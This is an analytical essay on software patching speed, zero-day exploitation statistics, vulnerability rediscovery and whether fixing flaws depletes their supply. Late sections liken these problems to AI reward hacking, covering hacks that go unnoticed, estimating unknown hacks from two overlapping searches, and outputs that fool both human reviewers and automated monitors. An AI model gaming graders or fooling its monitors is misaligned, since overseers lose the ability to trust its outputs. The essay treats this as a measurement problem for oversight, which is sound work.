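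A Kaplan–Meier curve, the standard kind of survival curve, handles open cases properly. For each day i, let n_i be the number of instances still open and under observation, and d_i the number that closed that day. The share still open after day t is then

S(t) = (1 − d_0/n_0) × (1 − d_1/n_1) × … × (1 − d_t/n_t).

In Cyentia's sample, 10 of the 1,000 instances closed on day 0, leaving 99% open. On day 1, 27 of the remaining 990 closed, so the open share fell to 0.99 × (1 − 27/990), or 96.3%. Another 23 were open on day 1, but nobody checked them again. The calculation includes them up to that day and then drops them, which avoids guessing when they closed. After three months, the estimated share still open is roughly 36%.

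Qualys' 9-day figure is probably the median for closed instances only. If 60–70% of instances are still open after a week and 35% after four weeks, a smooth curve through those points puts the median for all instances at around 14 to 17 days. Verizon's 43-day figure also seems to exclude flaws that weren't fully fixed. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws, and a median for all of them can't be calculated until at least half are fixed.

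The median time to fix a flaw can mislead in either direction, because it leaves out flaws that companies never fix and rises when they clear an old backlog. Its rise from 32 to 43 days would therefore be weak evidence of decline by itself. But the share of flaws fully fixed also fell, and the survival curve got worse, so organisations probably fell further behind in 2025.

### Did defenders slow down?

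Verizon suggested that the data might be a first measurement of a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on how fast any process that depends on human decisions can be. IT Brew reports that Alex Pinto, the report's lead author, told an audience that patching faster was now impossible. Abbasi agrees and attributes the limit to human triage, approvals and the restricted periods when staff may change live systems.

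His own figures allow a rough test. The table below assumes that his backlogs of 31 million and 184 million open instances are for 2022 and 2025, as they appear in his post. The bottom row and the 2022 percentage are this report's calculations.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances (millions) | 68.7 | 295.8 | 527.3 |
| Still open at day 28 | 45% | 27% | 35% |
| Closed by day 28 (millions) | 38 | 216 | 343 |

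Defenders closed about 59% more instances within four weeks in 2025 than in 2024, but the number of instances grew by 78%. Over the whole period, instances grew 7.7-fold and closures within four weeks grew about ninefold, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit. The share still open at day 28 fell a lot by 2024, then rose part of the way back in 2025.

The supposed ceiling on first-week fixes is also doubtful. Random Chaos' *Qualys*, a second-hand summary of the company's research, says that the share of vulnerabilities still open at day seven has risen from 56% to 63%. If that's correct, organisations used to fix 44% in the first week, which is above the ceiling.

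Instances are also a flawed measure of load, because the count goes up when Qualys gains a customer or an existing customer scans more machines. A new customer also brings its own staff to do the patching. The number of flaws per organisation is a better guide to how much harder the job has become. Verizon's median rose 45%, from 11 KEVs to 16. Culafi thinks AI-assisted bug hunting probably explains the surge in detections, but these records cover only flaws on CISA's list, and finding more bugs doesn't lengthen that list unless somebody exploits them.

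In 2025 the patching workload outgrew defenders' capacity, though probably by less than the instance counts imply. The mix of flaws may also have changed. If more of them were in equipment that is hard to take offline, patching would have taken longer regardless of workload. Separating these explanations would require comparing organisations whose workload jumped with similar ones whose workload didn't.

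Repairs to AI overseers could fall behind in the same way. If developers deployed ten times as many graders but only doubled the number of people repairing them, a growing share of flaws would wait for repair, even if each repair took no longer than before.

Abbasi argues that adding staff, tools or process can't close the gap. Yet he says a minority of organisations consistently patch faster than most because they start on likely targets before CISA lists them. Defenders patched 63.7 million instances before listing in 2025, 30% more than the year before, although these made up a smaller share of the total (12.1%, down from 16.6%). Early patching looks like a process improvement that works but hasn't spread far enough. Abbasi instead recommends automated remediation, which Qualys sells.

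Synack, which sells security testing, reports a large improvement over the same period. Its average time to remediation fell from 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours*. (This is a 40% drop, though the article also gives 47%.) Synack's most common finding was cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in other visitors' browsers. The flaw is often in a customer's own web application, where the customer has to write the fix as well as install it, so Synack's figure is closer to fix time plus deployment time. Its customers have also chosen to pay for regular testing, so they may be unusually keen to act on the results.

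Both trends can therefore be real. Commercial interest doesn't settle the matter either, because companies have an interest in both results. Qualys and Tenable, which also contributed to Verizon's report, sell products to organisations that are falling behind, and Synack benefits if testing appears to make its customers faster. The older Cyentia study was also sponsored by a company, Kenna Security, that sold software for deciding what to patch first.

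### Putting the two clocks together

Deployment time matters mainly in relation to the attackers' timing. A simple model assumes that half of the unpatched systems get the patch every h days, so h is a half-life. The share still open t days after the patch is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

Mandiant's average time to exploit was 63 days for 2018–19 and 5 days for 2023, so it is useful to check what share of systems would still be unpatched on those two days. The half-lives below are 2 days for a hypothetical fast updater, about 18 days to match the Qualys data, where 35% were still open at day 28, and the Verizon and Moody's medians.

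| Half-life h | Open on day 5 | Open on day 63 | Average wait for the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 18% | almost none | 3 days |
| 18 days | 82% | 9% | 26 days |
| 43 days | 92% | 36% | 62 days |
| 87 days | 96% | 61% | 126 days |

With a half-life of 43 days for unpatched systems, 36% are still open to attack on day 63, compared with 92% on day 5. Defenders can patch as fast as before and still be far worse off because attackers got faster. To get down to 36% by day 5, defenders would have to cut the half-life to about 3.4 days.

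Against a zero-day, every system is open on the day the patch comes out, whatever h is. It would be a mistake to conclude that patching speed stops mattering. The average system waits h/ln 2 days for its patch, or about 1.44h. If attackers start L days before the patch, the average correction lag per system is

L + 1.44h.

If attacks begin a week before a patch is released, the average machine is exposed to them for 69 days when the number of unpatched machines halves every 43 days, and for about 10 days when it halves every 2 days. Fast deployment can't prevent the first break-ins, but it removes most of the time in which later attackers could follow. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) uses a similar measure, the total number of days that machines stay exposed. It reports that 80% of the exposure to one flaw, Follina, fell outside the period that ordinary dashboards cover.

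Putting an average time-to-exploit straight into the formula would also be a mistake. In the earlier example of ten flaws, only one was exploited before its patch, but the mean of −7 days suggests that every system was open when attacks began. With a half-life of 2 days, only 3% of systems were still open on day 10, when the other nine flaws were first exploited. Averaged over all ten flaws, 13% of systems were open at first exploitation. With a half-life of 43 days, the figure is 87%, so the mean hides a large benefit from fast patching.

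The model has some serious limits:

- Verizon's 43 days is the time organisations take to finish with a flaw, so as a half-life for individual machines it is probably too pessimistic. Moody's 87 days may be as well, since its clock seems to start at disclosure.
- Real patching slows down over time. The Qualys first-week figures imply a half-life of 10 to 14 days, the first four weeks imply 18, and some machines never get the patch. For Microsoft's products in the Cyentia study, closing the first half of the flaws took 28 days, and closing half of what remained took another 152.
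- The formula treats all machines alike, although one unpatched web server may matter more than a thousand laptops behind a firewall. A company can also block the route of attack before it installs the patch, as a column in SC Media points out.
- The danger to an unpatched machine changes too. Verizon found that renewed exploitation of a flaw becomes less likely after about 30 days without an attack, and less likely again after 90 days and nine months, according to Culafi. A machine that stays open for a year isn't necessarily in twelve times as much danger as one that stays open for a month.

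### What direct measurements show

In their 2015 paper *The Attack of the Clones*, Antonio Nappa and colleagues tracked the patching of 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten popular desktop programs, such as browsers and document readers, using five years of data from 8.4 million computers. For the median vulnerability, at most 14% of the vulnerable computers had the patch by the time an exploit appeared.

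In the model, 14% of systems are patched when an exploit appears about a fifth of a half-life after the patch, which is day 9 for a half-life of 43 days. The model gives 8% for day 5, so the measurement and the formula show similarly low patching rates. However, the data are old, and programs that updated themselves did better even then, so the median program in the study is a poor guide to a modern browser.

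Volume 7 of the Cyentia series is more encouraging. At each point after a flaw's publication, it compares the share of eventual fixes that organisations have made with the share of all observed exploitation activity that has happened. Defenders "lead" when the first share is higher. Averaged over all the software, they led for the full two years after publication.

This is compatible with Nappa's result because Nappa and colleagues measured patching only until an exploit appeared, while the Cyentia Institute tracked attacks as they spread. In Cyentia's data, organisations detected attacks on 17% of exploited flaws on the first day that security products could recognise them, but that day accounted for less than 0.2% of all exploitation activity. Most attacks came much later, when many machines already had the patch.

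Defenders who are ahead on these curves can still be attacked. They could have made 60% of their fixes when 40% of the attacks had happened, and those attacks might all have hit machines in the unpatched 40%. Cyentia calls the overall lead more theoretical than practical, and it disappears for some products. Fixes for Google and Microsoft software stayed ahead of exploitation for all 24 months, while fixes for Siemens and WordPress software were ahead for only three. Attack curves varied much less between vendors than patching curves did, so whether defenders led depended largely on how easily customers could update.

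The lead also depended on whether the exploit code or the patch came out first. When the exploit code came first, exploitation activity began an average of 98 days earlier. Defenders didn't patch faster in these cases. The half-life was 112 days, compared with 97 when the patch came first. Cyentia concludes that publishing exploit code early helps attackers. That's plausible, but the exploits weren't assigned at random, and the study can't fully rule out that people write exploits early for flaws that attackers would have rushed to use anyway.

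### Deadlines for US agencies

CISA's patching deadlines for federal civilian agencies have become shorter and more selective. BOD 19-02, issued in 2019, gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws on internet-facing systems and 30 days for those rated one level lower. BOD 22-01, issued in 2021, set a deadline for each entry in the KEV catalogue, usually two weeks for new flaws. The 2021 directive required agencies to report their progress but didn't penalise them for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

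CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) replaced this with a rule based on four yes-or-no questions: whether the machine is reachable from a public network, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker could automate every step of the attack, and whether a successful attack would give total rather than partial control. CISA publishes the answers to the last three for every CVE, and each agency has to work out which of its own machines are exposed. The deadlines below come from CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

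| Publicly exposed? | Automatable? | Not in KEV, partial control | Not in KEV, total control | In KEV, partial control | In KEV, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days, with check |
| Yes | No | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days, with check |
| Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days, with check |

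The "check" is a forensic examination to see whether an attacker has already broken in. The rule also gives agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws on exposed machines, even if no one has reported an attack. In return, agencies can leave flaws in the lowest category unpatched until the next scheduled rebuild, with no fixed deadline.

CISA cites AI as one reason for urgency, because attackers who use it may need less time after a patch is released to exploit the flaw it fixes. The rules will also reach some private companies, because FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use, will require providers to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026).

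Three days is very fast compared with the data above. To patch 95% of affected machines in that time, an agency would need a half-life of about 17 hours. The organisations in Verizon's report fixed at best 30–40% of instances in a week. Most of them aren't federal agencies, though, and the directive requires this speed only for selected flaws.

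## Attacks that come before any patch exists

In August 2025, criminals were breaking into organisations that ran Oracle's E-Business Suite, a package of business software, using one or both of two flaws that Oracle had not yet patched. A customer that always patched within three days was therefore as exposed as one that never patched. Charrier and colleagues found that the attacks had begun by 9 August, and found suspicious activity from 10 July. Google began tracking the campaign in late September, when executives at many organisations were getting emails from senders who claimed to have stolen their data.

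Faster deployment can't help against a zero-day until someone notices the flaw. In the half-life model, the average correction lag is L + 1.44h, where h is the half-life and L is the attackers' head start, which is the time until the vendor learns of the flaw plus the time the vendor takes to fix it. Suppose an attack goes unnoticed for 312 days and the vendor then releases a patch at once. With a half-life of 43 days, the average lag is 374 days. If customers patched more than twenty times as fast, with a half-life of 2 days, the average lag would still be 315 days, about 16% shorter.

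### Google's yearly counts

Google's threat analysts counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, and their annual count has stayed between 60 and 100 since 2021. In 2025, 43 of the flaws (48%, the highest share so far) were in enterprise products, and 47 were in end-user products such as phones, desktop operating systems and browsers. About half of the enterprise flaws were in security and networking products.

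These are counts of flaws, and one attack may need several. Breaking into a modern phone can take a chain of three or more, so a single well-investigated phone hack can add that many to the yearly total. Mobile zero-days fell from 17 in 2023 to 9 in 2024, then rose to 15 in 2025. Charrier and colleagues attribute the rise partly to longer chains and partly to researchers recovering more complete chains than before.

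Google identified the probable users of 42 of the 90 zero-days exploited in 2025. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) lists 18 for commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware mainly to governments, 15 for state espionage groups and 9 for financially motivated groups. This was the first year Google attributed more zero-days to surveillance vendors than to traditional state groups. But the other 48 have no known user, so the ranking could easily be wrong.

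Google also revises its counts as it learns more. The table below combines figures from Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023), Stone and Sadowski's *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (2024), SecurityWeek's *Google Tracked 75 Zero-Days in 2024*, and the 2026 review by Charrier and colleagues. The ranges and limits are inferred from remarks about other years.

| Zero-days from | 2023 review | 2024 review | 2025 review | 2026 review |
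|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 | 106 | – | 60–100 |
| 2022 | 41 | under 65 | – | 60–100 |
| 2023 | – | 97 | 98 | 100 |
| 2024 | – | – | 75 | 78 |
| 2025 | – | – | – | 90 |

The big jumps for 2021 and 2022 probably reflect a change in scope more than late discoveries, because the 2024 review was the first that two Google teams produced together. The 2021 figure later fell. Stone and Sadowski called 106 the record, but the 2026 review puts the record at 100, in 2023.

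Recent revisions have raised Google's yearly counts by only 3 or 4%, and a similar one would take 2025 to about 93. Revisions mostly add flaws that people already knew about and later learned were exploited before the patch. Google may miss more than 3 or 4% of zero-days, because it files each flaw under the year of disclosure. A flaw that attackers have used unnoticed since 2024 isn't in any year's count, and if someone discloses it in 2027, it will count toward 2027.

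VulnCheck's half-year figures for 2026 suggest that attackers had exploited roughly 116 of the listed flaws by the day their CVE records appeared. That is more than Google counted in all of 2025, but it doesn't show a surge, because VulnCheck's measure includes attacks that began on publication day, possibly after the patch was released.

### How long attacks stay hidden

Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, found a way to date attacks that nobody had noticed at the time, a bit like testing stored blood samples for a disease that doctors have only just identified. They used data from the antivirus company Symantec:

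1. They listed publicly known flaws in Windows software, with disclosure dates, and matched them to malware that Symantec had linked to those flaws.
2. From antivirus reports, they collected the digital fingerprints of the malicious files.
3. They searched for those fingerprints in a log of programs that people had downloaded on 11 million real computers since February 2008. The log included files that nobody had recognised as malicious at the time.
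4. If a file turned up before the flaw's disclosure, they counted the flaw as a zero-day and took the first download as the start of the attack.

The paper identified 18 zero-days disclosed between 2008 and 2011, 11 of which had not been publicly known as zero-days. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with a median of 8 months and a mean of 312 days. The dates in the paper's table average about 360 days, so the 312 figure should be treated as approximate. Public databases had an exploit date for only four of the flaws, each within a day of disclosure. Time-to-exploit calculated from those dates would be roughly zero, even though the attacks had been running for at least eight months.

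Bilge and Dumitras describe their durations as lower bounds because their log goes back only to February 2008. Two of the attacks, including one on a flaw that the Stuxnet worm used, first appear in the opening two weeks of that month and could well be older. The method might also overestimate some durations. It treats any file that matches a worm's antivirus signature as evidence that the worm was using the flaw, but an earlier version of the worm may have spread by other means.

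Most of these attacks were small. For 15 of the 18 flaws, attacks reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. How far detection time governs the harm therefore depends on how harm is measured. If harm means the number of machines attacked, most of it comes after disclosure, when fast patching helps a lot. If it means damage to the few organisations singled out by a capable attacker, most of it may be over before a patch exists. Stuxnet, for example, was built to sabotage industrial control systems, and patching office laptops quickly afterwards did not undo that damage.

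### How long a secret lasts

The Symantec study could include only attacks that ended in disclosure. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, had data on exploits that were still secret. A group that develops exploits, identified by the pseudonym BUSBY, provided information on 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products.

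For each exploit, the report measured the time from BUSBY's discovery of the flaw until the flaw became publicly known. Many flaws were still secret when the data ended, so the report used the same survival methods that analysts apply to unpatched machines. The average life expectancy was 6.9 years, with a range of 5.4 to 8.8. The report describes this as the range in which any given exploit is likely to fall, but it must be the uncertainty in the average, because a quarter of exploits last less than 1.5 years and another quarter last more than 9.5. An exploit can also sit unused, so the average does not mean that attacks go on for seven years.

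The study's other well-known result is that outsiders find about 5.7% of a secret stockpile each year. Ablon explains the calculation in slides also titled *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. At the end of each year, the researchers counted the share of the stockpile that other people had found and made public, then removed those exploits and added any new ones. The collision rate is the median of these yearly percentages. It is 0.87% with 90-day periods and 40% when all 14 years are treated as a single period.

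The yearly collision rate is probably too low even for BUSBY. The exponential curve behind the 6.9-year estimate implies that about 13% of exploits would become public in a year, more than twice that rate. One likely reason is that the rate is a median, which gives no extra weight to the years in which outsiders found a lot. The yearly percentages had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, larger than the median.

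The source of the data is a bigger problem. Outsiders don't know who BUSBY is and can't examine its records to check the numbers. The set leaves out another 20 to 30 exploits because they were too sensitive, and these may differ from the rest. A supplier of secret exploits also benefits from the finding that other people rarely discover them, because it helps governments justify keeping flaws secret. None of this shows that the numbers are wrong.

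Governments want to know how often an adversary finds the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart had no adversary's stockpile to examine, so they used public discoveries as a stand-in, which they call a "weak assumption". An adversary who finds a flaw has good reason to keep quiet, and the flaw would then still appear in the data as known only to BUSBY.

Herr, Schneier and Morris found higher rates of duplicate reports in *Taking Stock* (2017), using records that other people can inspect. They counted how often two independent parties had reported the same flaw, among more than 2,600 flaws reported in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. The rate was 12.7% overall and ranged from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android.

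Herr and colleagues' first version gave an even higher estimate, 15 to 20% within a year, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. They then discovered that many of the duplicate reports for Chrome came from Google's automated testing system or from one person reporting the same bug repeatedly. The original abstract also suggested that rediscovery of flaws held by the US National Security Agency (NSA) might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected each year, but they dropped that claim from the revised version.

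RAND's 5.7% and the 12.7% from Herr and colleagues measure different things, so they don't show that rediscovery is twice as common as RAND thought. RAND's figure is the share of a private stockpile that becomes public in a year. The figure from Herr and colleagues is the share of reported bugs that somebody else also reported, and people have little reason to report a bug once the vendor has fixed it. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month. A flaw that stayed open for a year might therefore be rediscovered more than 12.7% of the time. But 12.7% could also be too high for flaws held by exploit developers, because people hunting for bugs in the same browser often use similar tools, while exploit developers may be looking in quite different places.

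The only comparison involving a real government stockpile covers only five serious NSA flaws, from a leak by a group called the Shadow Brokers. One of the five had already been found in use by someone else and patched. Herr and colleagues mention this 20% rate but advise scepticism, since nobody knows what fraction of the stockpile leaked.

Even if other bug hunters found 20% of secret flaws each year, four out of five would still be secret after a year. Defenders can't count on finding the same flaw independently, so to shorten a zero-day attack they usually have to detect the attack itself.

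### What a flat count can mean

Charrier and colleagues read the steady range of 60 to 100 as a sign that zero-day exploitation is stabilising. But a count of detected zero-days depends on two unknowns. If attackers use U zero-days in a year and defenders detect and disclose a share p of them, the expected count is

C = pU.

The counts alone don't show whether attackers used more or fewer zero-days in 2025 than in 2023, because the share that defenders catch may have changed. Suppose defenders caught half of all zero-days in 2023, so that the count of 100 reflected 200 in use. If they still caught half in 2025, the count of 90 means that use fell to 180. If they caught 60%, use fell to 150, but if they caught only 40%, it rose to 225.

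Google's researchers have warned for years that zero-day counts partly reflect how hard defenders look. TechRadar's *Google flags several major zero-day security threats* (2020) quotes Project Zero's observation that if defenders stopped looking, there would appear to be no zero-days. Google Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (2022) attributes that year's rise to better detection and more disclosure, and treats it as good news. When the count fell 40% in 2022, Google cautioned against calling it a clear-cut win.

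Some evidence suggests the plateau is real. Stone and Sadowski report that vendors' investments have almost eliminated kinds of flaw that were once common in end-user products. Browsers made up less than 10% of the 2025 total, well below their share in 2021 and 2022. But Charrier and colleagues think attackers have also become better at hiding, which may explain part of the fall. When Project Zero's yearly count was only 24, Maddie Stone, who wrote several of the earlier reviews, was increasingly convinced that defenders were detecting "smaller and smaller numbers" of the zero-days in use, according to the security company Duo.

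Detection also depends on where people can look. Routers, firewalls and other devices at the edge of a network mostly can't run the monitoring software that would reveal an intruder on a laptop. Google counted 14 zero-days in such devices in 2025 and says this probably understates the true number. PortSwigger's *Microsoft has the highest rate of zero days detected in the wild* reports that Microsoft may have topped the 2019 count partly because more people were watching its products. The number of investigators also affects the count. Google's own teams discovered 29 of the 97 zero-days in its first count for 2023, so a change in one company's staffing could noticeably change the total.

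The flat count is therefore weak evidence that zero-day use has stopped growing. Attackers are moving from browsers to edge devices, where p is lower, so a steady count could hide an increase. Better recovery of phone exploit chains has the opposite effect, raising the count without any extra attacks. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger. The counts do show that attackers have used at least several dozen zero-days a year since 2021.

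### Counting what nobody noticed

Records of reward hacking have the same gap, since a list of known hacks contains only the ones someone caught. Developers can partly fill it by keeping the outputs a model produces during training. Once they learn of a hack, they can search those outputs for its first appearance, much as Bilge and Dumitras searched old downloads. That would show how long the hack went unnoticed, but not how many others are still unknown.

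One way to estimate the number of unknown cases is to run two separate searches and see how much they overlap. Ecologists do this to count fish. They catch and mark some, release them, and check how many of the next catch have marks. If one search finds n₁ cases, another finds n₂, and m cases turn up in both, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂/m.

Bilge and Dumitras found 18 zero-days, Symantec's analysts had reported 31 for the same years, and 7 were on both lists. The formula gives about 80 in total, of which the two lists together contain 42, so both searches would have missed nearly half. (The yearly figures that the paper gives for Symantec actually add up to 43. Using that number raises the total to about 111, and the share missed is still around half.)

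The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't change a case's chance of being on the other, which probably isn't true here. The automated search was poor at spotting attacks through websites and documents, which the analysts could catch. Such differences reduce the overlap between the lists and make the estimate too high. Attacks that are easy for both to spot increase the overlap and make the estimate too low.

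An AI developer could try the same thing by having people and an automated monitor separately check the same sample of training outputs. If people found 20 kinds of reward hack, the monitor found 20, and only 5 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 80, with 45 still unknown. But an answer that is wrong in a way that convinces both the people and the monitor won't be on either list, and the more such answers there are, the further the estimate falls below the true total.

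## Whether fixing flaws uses up the supply

Suppose overseers estimate that 45 kinds of reward hack are still unknown, and can find and fix ten a year. They would finish in about five years if no new ones appeared, but if each year's new graders introduced another ten, the number left would stay at 45. Software patching has the same problem, because repairs make a program safer only if people remove flaws faster than developers add them.

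Let N_t be the number of flaws in a program at the start of year t. During the year, people find and fix a share f of them, and developers add a new ones. The next year starts with

N_{t+1} = (1 − f)N_t + a.

The table below follows a program that starts with 1,000 flaws and has 20% of them fixed each year.

| New flaws a year | Fixed in year 1 | Fixed in year 5 | Left after 5 years | Long-run total (a/f) |
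|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 82 | 328 | 0 |
| 100 | 200 | 141 | 664 | 500 |
| 200 | 200 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the bottom row, defenders fix 1,000 flaws in five years, but the total is the same at the end as it was at the start. Without those fixes, it would have doubled.

A falling number of fixes is the usual evidence that the supply of flaws is running out, but the number of fixes (f times N), like the yearly zero-day counts, also depends on how hard people look.

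### Sparse and dense flaws

In a 2014 essay, the security writer Bruce Schneier asked whether software vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Suppose attackers secretly know ten flaws in a program, and defenders find and fix ten at random. If the program has 20 flaws, the defenders will on average fix five of the ten that the attackers know. If it has 10,000, they have about a one in a hundred chance of fixing even one of those ten. Finding and fixing flaws therefore makes people much safer only when flaws are sparse.

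Ten years earlier, Eric Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) had used the dense case to question whether well-meaning researchers should disclose flaws at all. Disclosure informs attackers as well as defenders, and many machines stay unpatched for months, so it leads to break-ins with some expected cost C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, nothing happens unless an attacker finds the same flaw. In that case there is a period of secret attacks, costing C_priv, and then the public phase as well. If p is the probability that an attacker finds the flaw, disclosure reduces the expected harm only when

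p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

Suppose a flaw does 100 units of damage in the public phase and 25 in the secret phase. Disclosing it reduces expected damage only if p, the chance that attackers would otherwise find it, is above 80%. If the software has many flaws, p is close to zero for any one of them, and disclosure does net harm.

### Rescorla's search for a trend

Rescorla tested for depletion with ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities, as it stood in May 2003. He followed individual software releases. Each release ships with a fixed set of flaws, and he assumed that patches add no new ones, so a is zero and the number of discoveries should fall over time, as in the top row of the table.

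He found no reliable fall in the rate of discovery. Regressions found no statistically significant trend in the number of flaws found per quarter in any of the four releases he examined (Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0). He then grouped flaws by the year in which they first appeared, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group had a clear decline. When he pooled all 1,391 usable flaws, discoveries did fall with age. But the pooled data exaggerate depletion, because a program released in 2000 can't have a six-year-old flaw in a database that ends in 2003. The paper gives the half-life from this best case for depletion as 2.5 years in one place and about 3.5 in another, while its fitted curve implies 2.8.

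Even at that rate of depletion, he wasn't convinced that disclosure does more good than harm. He gave later harm less weight than harm today, discounting it by 3% to 12% a year. Disclosure then reduces total harm only if a flaw that attackers find first does more damage than one that researchers disclose, by at least 12% at the 3% discount rate or 52% at the 12% rate.

Rescorla failed to find a trend in the rate of discovery, but he claimed only that he couldn't rule out a constant rate. His samples were small, with 39 flaws for FreeBSD and 51 for Red Hat. The best-fitting straight line sloped downward for three of the four releases and for all four year groups, which is slight evidence of depletion. He also had no measure of how hard people were searching. If more researchers took up Windows NT as it became popular, discoveries could have held steady while the supply of flaws shrank.

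Daniel Whelan (2004), in a Bugtraq mailing list reply titled *Paper announcement*, compared Rescorla to a man on a leaking ship who bails for a while, sees that the water is no lower, and goes off to trim the sails. This comparison corresponds to the bottom row of the table. It doesn't really answer Rescorla, who had chosen fixed releases so that new code would not add flaws. But it fairly describes the software most people run, because that software keeps getting new code.

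### OpenBSD's original flaws

Two years later, Ozment and Schechter did find depletion in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They studied 15 versions of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its focus on security, over 7.5 years. Rescorla had relied on ICAT for the list of versions each flaw affected, but ICAT often left out old versions, which makes flaws look newer than they are. Ozment and Schechter instead searched the source code's history by hand to find when each flaw first appeared.

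Of the 140 flaws reported during the study, 87 had been in the software from the start. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. In a statistical model, the expected rate fell from one report every 20 days at the beginning to one every 42 days at the end. The model also estimated that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws, which would leave about 42.

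The decline was slow. It took at least 2.6 years to find the first half of the original flaws that came to light. Ozment's earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), had estimated a faster decline, but he later added a note asking readers to use the newer result. The 67.6% estimate is also uncertain, because six of the seven models that the pair tried didn't fit the data acceptably.

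Like Rescorla's, the study couldn't correct for the effort spent looking for flaws. If OpenBSD's volunteers lost interest in old code and moved on to new features, reports of old flaws would fall even if the supply weren't shrinking. Ozment and Schechter reasoned that if even OpenBSD had shown no decline, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either, but a decline in OpenBSD doesn't imply one in Windows.

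In the same data, developers fixed all 140 reported flaws, 53 of which came in with new code during the study. They therefore removed far more known flaws than they added, but this comparison is rough. The count of 53 will be too low because people had less time to find the newer flaws.

A longer study partly supports the view that fixing flaws uses up the supply. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues studied 22 years of OpenBSD and nine of Firefox, and found that the number of flaws per million lines of code fell in both. In newly written code, that rate fluctuated without steadily improving, so the gains came mostly from cleaning up old code. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the newest releases also look better than they are, because people haven't yet found all their flaws.

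### Low counts and low effort

OpenSSL, the encryption library that much of the web relies on, shows that a low count of known flaws doesn't mean software is safe. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read data from the memory of servers using the library. By the end of 2016, the number of code changes per month had tripled and developers had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities, according to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020). These flaws had been in the code all along, but few people had been looking for them.

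Economists' models of security usually assume diminishing returns, so each further fix should take more work than the last. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, looked for this in vulnerability fixes for Mozilla's software and two Apache projects. For Mozilla and Apache Tomcat, the number of people committing fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes, so fixes per person stayed roughly steady. If the supply of flaws were shrinking, that figure should have fallen. However, counting committers can miss the work of finding flaws, which can take weeks and is often done by someone else.

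### What the age of a flaw can show

The amount of searching affects the number of flaws found more than it affects how old they are when fixed. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) estimated this age for more than 5,000 flaws in 11 open-source projects in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* Their automatic method is often wrong by more than two years for a single flaw, but the errors mostly cancel in a large sample. The average age was about four years. Project averages ranged from two years for Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, to more than eight for the network tool Tcpdump, with OpenSSL at seven.

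The average age of flaws when they were fixed also rose by about 43 days each year. Alexopoulos and colleagues consider two explanations. The optimistic one is that developers now add fewer flaws, so the ones left to fix are getting older. The pessimistic one is that developers add flaws at least as fast as they fix them, and the flaws are getting older because the code is getting older.

They favour the pessimistic explanation because the ages of flaws at fixing follow an exponential curve, with many young flaws and progressively fewer old ones, and the curve kept that shape as the average age rose. If developers had stopped adding flaws five years ago, every flaw fixed today would be at least five years old.

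This rules out a sudden stop but not a gradual improvement. If each flaw has a constant 25% annual rate of being found and new flaws arrive steadily, the average age is four years. If the arrival of new flaws instead declines at a constant rate of 5% a year, older flaws make up more of the mix. The ages still follow an exponential curve, but their average settles at 1/(0.25 − 0.05), or five years. The optimistic story can therefore explain both the rising age and the unchanged shape. Alexopoulos and colleagues' evidence seems close to neutral between the two stories.

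### Fixing one flaw or removing a class

All of these studies treat flaws as separate, but programmers make the same kind of mistake repeatedly, so a patch may fix one instance and leave similar ones in place. Google's 2023 review of zero-days found that 17 of the 41 it counted for 2022 were variants of previously reported flaws. In some cases the vendor had blocked the route an exploit used without correcting the underlying mistake, and attackers found another route to it.

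Each of those patches reduced N by one, when a more thorough repair might have reduced it by several. The better outcome is to make a whole class of flaw impossible. Ariel Waissbein of Core Security argued in a 2004 email exchange with Rescorla that the real benefit comes when the security community learns from its mistakes and finds conclusive solutions to well-defined problems. Rescorla's paper had already exempted research on new classes of flaw, automatic discovery and defences from its criticism.

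Memory safety is the best-known example. In C and C++, a program can write past the end of the memory set aside for some data, and attackers can use this to take control. A programmer can fix one such flaw by adding a missing length check. Languages such as Rust, Java and Kotlin enforce the check everywhere except in sections that a programmer marks as exempt.

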